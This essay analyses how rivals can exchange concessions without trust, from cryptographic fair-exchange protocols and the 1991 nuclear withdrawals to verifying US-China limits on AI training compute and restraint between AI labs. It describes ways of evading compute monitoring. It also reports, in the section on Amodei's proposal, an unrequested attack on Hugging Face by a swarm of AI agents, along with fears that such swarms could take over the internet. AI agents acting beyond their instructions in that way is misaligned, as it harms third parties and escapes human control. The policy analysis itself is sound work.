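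A gains nothing by quitting as soon as it learns the answer. Suppose A's level is 3. If B's level is 1 or 2, B already knows the answer. If B's level is 3 or higher, A does not have more missiles, and B will reach the same answer by assuming that A's level is 3.

The same method lets two governments find out whether both would accept a proposed deal. Each privately answers yes or no, and they learn only whether both said yes. Schelling noticed that proposing a bargain may make the proposer look eager, and this method could help with that. But it can't ensure honest answers, because a government could say yes merely to find out whether its rival would.

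Asharov, Beimel and colleagues (2024), in *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions*, worked out exactly which yes-or-no questions two parties can settle fairly. Most deals between rivals are swaps, which still cannot be done fairly.

When there are more than two parties and most are honest, the problem largely disappears, because they can share out the information so that the honest ones can finish without the cheats. With only two parties, an honest majority requires both to be honest, so the guarantee fails as soon as one cheats. Bringing in allies does not help if each side brings the same number and they all cheat when their patron does. Beimel, Omri and Orlov point out in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that Cleve's limit applies whenever at least half the parties can be malicious.

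### Small pieces, referees and deposits

In the summer of 1980, according to Gordon, Blum suggested to Even a way around the impossibility argument. The two sides first swap encrypted signatures and then take turns revealing their keys one bit at a time, so neither side is ever more than one bit ahead.

Each side needs assurance that the other's bits are genuine. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) provides this with pairs of keys. Suppose each side has 20 pairs, and its signature counts as given once the other side holds both keys of any one pair. A cryptographic procedure first gives the other side one key from each pair, without the sender learning which. Both sides then release all their keys bit by bit. To withhold its signature, a cheat has to falsify a key in every pair, with a one in two chance each time that the other side already has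 that key and notices. The chance of escaping detection in all 20 pairs is about one in a million.

If one side stops early, the other needs about twice as much computation as the first to find its missing bits. This is why Even and colleagues had to assume that both sides have roughly equal computing power. If one side's computers are 1,000 times faster, it can stop when the remaining search would take it an hour. The other side would then need about 2,000 hours, or twelve weeks.

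Another substitute is a referee who steps in only when something goes wrong. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed such a protocol for exchanging signatures. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner explain in *Fair Exchange* that the referee is useful only if it can produce the missing item, cancel the one already delivered or pay compensation. With prior arrangement, a referee can produce a missing signature, but it cannot take back military secrets, such as the location of submarines, once a rival has learned them. Two dominant rivals also have no neutral party to act as referee.

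The third substitute makes a side lose money if it quits. In 2014 Iddo Bentov and Ranjit Kumaresan, and separately Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues, proposed using Bitcoin, a currency with a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Each side commits to its secret and locks up a deposit. Under the ledger's rules, a side gets its deposit back if it reveals the committed secret by a deadline. Otherwise, the deposit goes to the other side. A side can still quit after learning the other's secret, but it loses its deposit, so the deposit has to be worth more than the secret.

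Such a ledger is in effect a neutral party. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange is impossible without an identified participant that everyone trusts in advance. The ledger fills that role by relying on an honest majority of outsiders, since most of the computing power behind it belongs to people with no stake in the deal.

A ledger like Bitcoin's is neutral enough for two companies swapping files, but it is doubtful for two superpowers. The University of Cambridge estimated that about two thirds of Bitcoin's computing power was in China in 2020, and a government can give orders to the owners of machines on its territory. A ledger stays neutral only as long as corrupting it costs more than the deposits are worth. It also cannot be used to verify that anyone has scrapped a missile, because its rules can only check digital facts, such as whether a revealed number matches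 an earlier commitment.

### Splitting a concession into steps

Economists and strategists reached similar ideas without cryptography. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to keep their own million once the other has paid. If they contribute in small instalments, each risks only one instalment at a time. Schelling thought the main purpose of the early payments was to show that the payer understands how much the rest of the deal depends on trust.

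Suppose A and B each agree to make a concession that the giver values at 100 and the receiver values at 160. If A makes its whole concession first, B can walk away and A loses 100. If each side instead splits its concession into 20 equal steps and they alternate, with A going first, each step is worth 5 to the giver and 8 to the receiver. If B walks away, at most one of A's steps, worth 5 to A, goes unreturned.

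Once A has made its twentieth and last concession, B can withhold its own and save 5. A foresees this and withholds that concession, and by backward induction neither side makes any of the earlier ones. Dividing the concessions into 100 steps reduces the amount at risk in each step to 1, but the same reasoning still applies.

B has a reason to finish if it would otherwise lose something, such as a deposit or a later deal that it wants. What B stands to lose must be worth slightly more to it than 5, compared with more than 100 if the deal were not split into steps. Splitting the deal therefore reduces the penalty needed but does not eliminate it. Only B has to put something at stake, because A moves first in every round and always has B's next step to look forward to.

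Another remedy is to exchange concessions in a series of steps that has no last step. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002), the economists Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas modelled two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. A player cannot take back what it has given, so it can punish cheating only by giving nothing more. Each player therefore makes today's concession so that the other will keep making concessions later.

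Applied to the example, with both sides now moving at the same time, their logic sets a limit on how fast the steps can shrink. Let a be what a unit of concession costs the giver and b what it is worth to the receiver. A side that skips its current step saves a times that step, and loses its net gain of b − a per unit on all later ones. If every step is a fraction f of the one before, compliance pays when

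a ≤ (b − a)·δf/(1 − δf), which simplifies to f ≥ a/(δb).

With a = 100, b = 160 and a discount factor of 0.95, f must be at least 0.66. The first step can cover 34 percent of the whole concession, the next 22 percent, then 15 percent, and so on without end. After six steps the two sides have completed about 92 percent of the deal.

Lockwood and Thomas also found that the process usually stops short of the best outcome. Often each further concession benefits the receiver less than the one before, or harms the giver more. As b falls towards a, the condition can be met only if the steps grow instead of shrinking, which cannot continue for long. With a δ of 0.95, cooperation ends where the receiver gains only about 5 percent more from a further concession than the giver loses, although both would still gain a little from going on.

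Disarmament is also difficult because equal cuts are not equally dangerous. Ten hidden missiles hardly matter while the other side still has 500, but they could be decisive once it has none. The risk from cheating therefore grows as the rivals run out of future gains that give them a reason to comply. Two rivals would find it easier to cut their arsenals deeply than to abolish them.

### Hostages and collateral

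Rulers once secured their promises by exchanging hostages. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that businesses still do something similar. Building a plant to serve one customer leaves a supplier at that customer's mercy, so the supplier may refuse to build it unless the customer also puts something valuable at risk.

With the standard payoffs, suppose each side gives the other a hostage worth 3 to its owner, which the holder keeps if the owner breaches. Like the court's damages of 3, the risk of losing the hostage makes restraint the better choice even if the two sides play only once.

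Without a court, however, the holder decides whether a breach has occurred. If the hostage is also worth 3 to the holder, the holder gains by inventing a breach and keeping the hostage. Williamson advised choosing something the giver values and the holder does not. A king with two daughters he loves equally, one beautiful and one plain, should hand over the plain one, since her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

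Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe a taxi passenger who tears a 100-euro note in two and gives the driver half before the journey. The driver cannot spend half a note, and the passenger gains nothing by keeping the other half at the end. This protects each of them from a greedy partner, but not from one who would break the deal out of spite.

States could use frozen bank deposits or factories on each other's soil as hostages. The ABM Treaty did something similar by leaving cities vulnerable. Hostages are least effective against a breakout, because a state that wins a decisive lead may be able to demand its deposits back and so does not expect to lose them. They are more useful against breaches that leave the injured side strong enough to keep what it holds.

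### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

The superpowers once exchanged large concessions without a treaty, a timetable of small steps or any collateral. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, which consisted of about 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar measures, and in January 1992 Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia.

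Neither side could check much of what the other had pledged in 1991. In 1989 American scientists had detected a cruise missile's warhead aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* by placing an instrument on the missile's launch tube. The pledges did not include that kind of access. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock of short-range warheads ranged from about 12,000 to more than 21,000, so even a complete count of the warheads Russia destroyed would not have shown how many were left.

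The exchange worked partly because the United States gave up little by going first. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance in eastern Europe, had dissolved that summer, and many American short-range weapons in Germany could now hit only countries that were no longer enemies. A failed coup in Moscow in August had also made American officials worry about who controlled Soviet warheads. They wanted those warheads in secure storage quickly, and negotiating inspections would have taken years. Bush would probably have wanted to withdraw many of the American weapons even if Gorbachev had not responded.

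The withdrawals are therefore good evidence that an unverified exchange can produce large cuts in weapons their owners no longer value much, but weaker evidence that it can do so for weapons either side would miss. Russia later reported that it had cut its short-range arsenal by three quarters, which outsiders could not confirm. When an American official complained in 2004 that Russia had not fully kept its pledges, the Russian foreign ministry replied that the pledges had been a goodwill gesture, not an obligation.

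## Limits on AI development between the United States and China

The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 worked partly because the American and Soviet governments were glad to be rid of many of the weapons. But the United States and China are each spending heavily to get more of what an AI agreement would limit, so neither is likely to rely on the other's word.

Daley works through one agreement the two governments might make. They would set a compute threshold, measured as the amount of computation used to train a model. Neither would allow a training run above the threshold unless the developer declared it in advance and accepted monitoring. Developers could still train models of any size, but each government would have warning of the other's progress. Laboratories, cloud companies and data centre operators would keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A joint technical office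 would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if the two did not match.

### What monitors would have to see

Engineers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assesses how easily governments could find AI chip clusters of various sizes, counted in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The table adds how long each cluster would take to reach two possible FLOP thresholds if its chips ran at half their top speed.

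| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would mostly cover sites that intelligence agencies could find without help, because these sites are large and use a lot of power. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would also cover clusters that the agencies might never notice.

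The largest sites are the easiest to find but leave the least time to react. If inspectors had a one in thirty chance of visiting a site on any given day, they would arrive during a 116-day run 98 percent of the time, but during a 12-day run only 33 percent of the time. In the earlier example of a decisive breakout, a rival had to notice at least 58 percent of attempts in time. Occasional visits would therefore not be enough for the largest sites, which need instruments that record continuously.

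Monitors who find the chips still need to know how they are being used, because the same cluster can train a new model, run an old one for customers or analyse intelligence. They may therefore want several kinds of information, each of which reveals something besides compliance. The last column draws mainly on Daley's account.

| What monitors observe | What it shows about the threshold | What else it reveals |
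|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The largest run the site could complete | How fast the state could mobilise computing power |
| Connections between chips | Whether they could train one model together | Where the bottlenecks are |
| Power use | When the chips are busy | How reliable the site is and when big projects start |
| Network traffic | Whether the work looks like training | Which sites do national security work |
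| The workload itself | What the chips computed | How a leading laboratory trains its models |

The workload is the most convincing evidence and the most damaging to share, because a company that showed it to a rival would reveal its most valuable industrial process.

Catching a violation early matters more for AI than it did for missiles. An inspector who found a banned missile could watch its owner destroy it, but a finished model is a file. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and nobody can prove that no copies remain. When a developer declares a training run, monitors can follow it from the first day. If a developer hides a run at a declared site, monitors will notice in time only if their instruments report continuously. At an undeclared site, detection depends on intelligence agencies, which may well be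 too late. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious site, and penalties agreed beforehand, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to the other side's market.

### Who builds the equipment and who judges

Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter agreement than Daley's. They think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could cause human extinction, so their draft treaty would halt its development, possibly for decades. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be at a declared site. Sixteen H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer who stays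 under the chip limit can hardly exceed the training limit.

Within 120 days, each country would give a joint technical body a register of its clusters, and would update it at least every 90 days. The body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. At declared sites, it could use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It could also require slow connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training moves far more data between chips than running a finished model does, so chips with slow connections could run models for customers but not train a large one.

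The joint body would choose the monitoring methods and lead the development of better ones, but the two governments would control the body. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve every run above 10²² FLOP in writing. A veto is sensible here because a disagreement stops the run. The article on governance also leaves the approval of challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites, to a council that acts by consensus, so that article, read by itself, would let a suspected government refuse an inspection.

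The draft also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive data centres, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies. This makes the treaty easier to sign, but a government would probably put a forbidden project in one of these centres.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (July 2025), assumes that treaties may have to cover even secret military uses of AI, that developers can train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss, and that algorithms may improve quickly. It still concludes that states could verify rules on data centre computations within a few years if they made a serious effort, though not with today's equipment.

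One proposed scheme has two parts. Each data centre would contain verification hardware with a single narrow purpose, and the two states would create a joint data centre, verified by both, that can run computations without exposing their content. The hardware might, for example, record a hash of everything that passes between the chips, which would commit the operator to one account of what the chips did. To check that account, the operator would send encrypted data to the joint data centre, which would release only the result.

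Both sides would have to examine the joint data centre's hardware and code, so that neither relied on equipment only the other had inspected. Each government would then judge the other's compliance from the results. A recorder that does one job is also much easier to take apart and understand than an AI chip. This matters because neither country could readily trust the other's chips to report their own activity, and the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that on-chip reporting mechanisms able to withstand a capable state are two to five years away. The joint data centre's processors could also be rigged, but its builders would have to solve that problem for only one building, not for every data centre in both countries.

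The joint data centre could also check an operator's declarations of what its chips did by re-running randomly chosen pieces of the work and comparing the answers. If the operator lied about 1 percent of the pieces, a checker that re-runs 300 of them has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. If it lied about 10 percent, re-running 29 gives the same chance. Scher and colleagues list re-running among the methods their joint body could use.

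The comparison is not exact, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different last digits. The checker has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat will try to stay within the tolerance. Re-running also shows only that the declared work is genuine. The chips could have done other work as well, unless the declared work accounts for nearly all of their time. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an unexplained 5 percent of the time is equivalent to 5,000 chips running continuously, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days.

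Whoever re-runs the work needs the code, the data and the model, which no company would hand to a rival. This method therefore depends on the joint data centre or something like it. It also depends on chip tracking, because even a perfect check of declared chips is of little use if many others are undeclared.

### The first pilots

Engineers have started to build parts of these systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two projects under way in 2026, one at the hardware engineering firm Amodo and one at the start-up Lucid Computing. Amodo is building a re-running system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system uses network taps, which copy the traffic between machines, and DiFR, a method for comparing a model's outputs with those of a repeat run despite small numerical differences. Amodo is also working on hashing network traffic, analysing power use and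 wiping memory. Wiping memory could erase a half-trained model that an operator was hiding on its chips.

Lucid operates a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. This is better than an ordinary demonstration because the team controls the test plan. It also publishes its results, including negative ones. But these accounts come from the developers, and the article gives no figures for how often either system catches a false declaration or raises a false alarm. Success on a few racks would also be limited evidence that the monitoring would work at a hostile state's 100,000-chip site.

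Daley would like scientists from both countries to test such systems before negotiators harden their positions. During the Cold War, the Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear testing and developed methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with parallel national trials or unofficial ones.

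### Ways around a compute threshold

The most obvious way to cheat is to train at an undeclared site. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Governments could track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones using sales records, power data and whistleblowers.

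Recent experience with American export controls is less encouraging. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use, and that smugglers took others into China. The United States failed to prevent this despite having strong reasons to do so. However, earlier reporting had accused the Commerce Department of ignoring the smuggling, so the failure may reflect a lack of effort more than the difficulty of tracking chips. Chinese companies also rent chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would need those governments' help.

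Compute thresholds also become outdated. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² FLOP to match a model trained today with 10²⁴. The draft treaty would allow that training run without approval, and 16 H100s could complete it in a week. A single discovery can reduce the computation needed even faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

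Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. This looks like the weakest part of the plan, because a new algorithm may fit on a few pages, which would make it hard to detect, like a biological weapons experiment and unlike a missile silo. In an emergency, the head of the joint body could also lower the thresholds for 30 days, after which the change would need both governments' agreement.

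The problem is milder for Daley's agreement, which only has to provide warning. The two sides could lower its threshold every year without forbidding anything. But each reduction would extend the agreement to more and smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

Developers can give a trained model new abilities without another training run by letting it reason for longer before it answers. The draft treaty limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, but that limit does not cover longer reasoning.

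It also would not cover a finished model that does AI research. Running such a model is not training, so monitors could correctly certify that a site had done no training and still miss the start of a breakout. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models have improved greatly since then, so that judgement is little reassurance now. Amodo suggests it would be more useful to verify that the model a company uses for its own AI research is a specific one that has passed certain tests. The two governments would then have to agree on the tests.

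Daley still defends training computation as a near-term measure because a large training run needs so many chips and so much power that it leaves evidence before the model is ready. But he treats computation as a warning sign and expects the two sides to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

### Separating proof from secrets

Daley's main worry is that better analysis helps spies as well as monitors. Suppose a data centre reports only whether it is running anything above the threshold, once a day. After a year, the rival has 365 answers that show how often the laboratory starts a large run and how long each one lasts. By comparing them with satellite images, hiring and publications, it might work out when the next model is due. It can also keep the answers and analyse them again in ten years with better AI. A government will share less if it expects a rival to use its reports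 in these ways.

Daley calls the remedy filterability. A filterable monitoring system separates proof of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see is not enough. Zero-knowledge methods can limit what one exchange reveals, but not what a rival learns from other sources. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that anyone could do the same for frontier AI against a hostile state.

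Better analysis of satellite images can make a deal easier because, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, it reduces the access needed to deter cheating. A deal becomes harder when better analysis of inspection records reduces how much access is safe to allow. Daley's argument therefore holds mainly if AI extracts more information from inspection records than from evidence that governments already collect from outside. The two sides could partly limit what the records reveal by reporting on a fixed schedule, using broad categories instead of exact figures, and deleting the raw data quickly.

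### The talks of 2026

The actual talks between Washington and Beijing are at a much earlier stage. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The governments then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years.

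In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume talks. Expectations were low. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, consultant Paul Triolo thought the first meeting might settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, matches the White House account described in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), except in what it calls the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua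 used "artificial intelligence". In its summary of the talks, China added that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*.

On 16 November, three days before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its chip controls. The new rule restricts exports to overseas data centres that Chinese companies use to train models. It also requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for licences to buy advanced chips. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the commerce secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

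In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, also quotes him as saying that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own.

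The chip controls could help and hinder a later agreement. Licensing gives the United States practice in tracking chips. But the controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and American monitors would find it harder to count chips from Chinese factories than chips from Taiwan.

### Which promises anyone could check

Each government can see whether the dialogue takes place and can test the incident channel by using it, but it cannot easily tell whether the other side has kept quiet about an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Until the two governments settle this, one accused of hiding an incident can answer that it had nothing to report. The channel may still help prevent retaliation over false alarms.

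The military pledge is close to impossible to check. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Bessent described it both as a promise that humans take part in any military decision that AI makes and as a narrower promise that no major military operation begins without a human involved. An air defence system that fires by itself within seconds would break the broader promise but perhaps not the narrower one.

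Even with agreed wording, compliance would be hard to verify. An inspector visiting a command post might not be able to tell whether its officers make decisions or simply approve whatever the software recommends, and the owner could change the software after the visit. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited degree today, and to a limited degree after five years of serious work. The pledge may hold anyway because neither government has an obvious reason to let software start a war, but in that case it requires little of either of them.

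The chip controls are American rules, so they contain no promise for China to verify. No joint commitment limits the size of training runs or requires anyone to declare them, although such declarations would be far easier to check than the military pledge.

### A lead, parallel measures or a treaty

Some American officials would rather keep a lead than bargain. Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. The leader has the strongest case against monitoring, because it has more valuable secrets to lose and because monitoring gives advance warning to the side that would otherwise be surprised.

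Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A lead of that size protects the United States only while it keeps racing, unless AI soon automates AI research and makes the lead decisive. In that case, China would have the most reason to take risks to keep the lead from becoming decisive.

Each government could also start with its own domestic agencies and rules. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds, an endorsement by the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". Parallel national rules would reveal no secrets to foreign inspectors, and they would respond to a Chinese concern. According to ThePrint, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, said the Chinese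 side had questioned whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

A rival can read parallel rules but cannot see whether a government applies them to its own secret projects. Such rules work better against dangers that both countries already want to avoid, such as criminals misusing a model. They do much less to slow a race, because each side may suspect that the other is only pretending to hold back.

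Some advocates of cooperation do not expect trust to come first. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. On Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman said that a long-running unofficial dialogue between the two countries rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust. A self-enforcing agreement also depends on mutual interest rather than trust.

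Scher and colleagues want a treaty soon because they expect verification to become harder each year as chips spread and algorithms improve. They admit that under a treaty the world would lose some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They accept these serious drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable. A government that thinks the risk is far lower will decide the treaty is not worth them. Scher and colleagues also expect that a pause by the two countries alone would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, so the two would have to impose it on everyone else.

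Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and suggest starting with transparency measures. Daley's agreement could be one of these. The two governments could first try it on one data centre each, much as the United States and the Soviet Union measured one nuclear explosion at each side's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

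## Restraint between two leading AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have no right to inspect each other, and neither can punish the other except by competing harder. In that respect they resemble two superpowers. But both are American companies, so the US government could act as an outside enforcer by demanding their records, fining them or stopping them from training a model. As of late 2026, though, no law sets a common pace of AI development for it to enforce.

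### A referee with no rule to apply

A Californian law passed in 2025 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If both companies wrote the same slower pace into their frameworks, California could in principle fine whichever one broke it. But that fine is trivial compared with the value of a lead, and a company can change its framework as long as it publishes its reasons. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three such laws described recent incidents in which AI agents hacked companies as a warning shot.

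In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for a possible federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes several of the details. Under the proposal, outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use. A company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

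Such a law would do for the two companies what a court does for the roofer and the homeowner. Evaluators would observe the companies, and an agency would judge and punish violations. Neither company would have to rely on the other's patience or fear of retaliation. But for now the companies have to manage without such a law. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September and that Republicans have largely taken the same position.

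### The July statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories. A copy of the list saved that evening, in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. The total later reached 1,324. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

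The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary. At least one member of Congress, Gottheimer (2026), backed the statement and also called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

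Individuals signed the statement, so it does not commit any company to anything, but OpenAI came close to endorsing it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signatories argued that competition keeps any single company from slowing down alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) relays a similar, earlier argument from Anthropic that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. This is convincing for a long pause, because the leading companies are only months apart, but less so for a short one, which might cost a company some revenue without changing its position.

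The statement may still have reduced one obstacle to cooperation, the companies' doubts about each other. Similar doubts seem to have led many people to defect in experiments. Each company's leaders now know that many of their rival's senior researchers share their worries, though not how the rival itself would act if it had a chance to get six months ahead.

### Amodei's proposal and OpenAI's answer

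Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that AI companies should slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

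The essay proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, and Amodei called them the key to verifying any promise about pace.

Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He later wrote that pacing did not mean stopping and that OpenAI would not wait for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He also welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic,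 Google on AI Safety*).

Embedded evaluators could give the two companies the neutral verifier that the superpowers lacked. Amodei suggests METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. If METR had staff in both companies, it could tell each whether the other was keeping a promise without revealing how the other trains its models. Information barriers serve the same purpose in warhead inspections, but they use a machine instead of people. This arrangement would work only if the evaluators could see every project and report a breach without losing their access.

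Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. They answer to regulators who can punish a bank, whereas METR can only publish what it finds or withdraw. Voluntary evaluators therefore help more with detecting a breach than with deterring one.

### When restraint looks like a cartel

The law most relevant to a private pact is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise between rivals to improve their products more slowly closely resembles a promise to produce less, as in Green and Porter's cartels. An American court would not enforce an illegal pact, and it might punish the companies for keeping it.

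Good intentions may not be much of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on engineers bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court ruled that competitors could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Companies can often defend shared technical standards, so an agreement on how to test models is probably legally safer than one on how fast to improve them.

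Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a complaint based almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, which the plaintiffs treat as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. They treat Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they accept that any company may slow down on its own.

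The legal distinction between acting alone and acting together makes self-enforcement harder. Anthropic can safely announce that it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research. But if it will wait regardless of what OpenAI does, OpenAI has no reason to match it. Anthropic could give OpenAI a reason by announcing that it will wait only if OpenAI does too, but that sounds much more like an offer of an agreement. The companies could still watch and copy each other without discussing it, since American courts do not treat parallel behaviour by itself as a conspiracy. However, they would then lack the communication that helped people cooperate in experiments.

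Legal risk also makes the deal worth less. If the expected cost of lawsuits were 1 per period, mutual restraint would be worth 2 to each company instead of 3, and the discount factor each needs would rise from 0.50 to 0.75.

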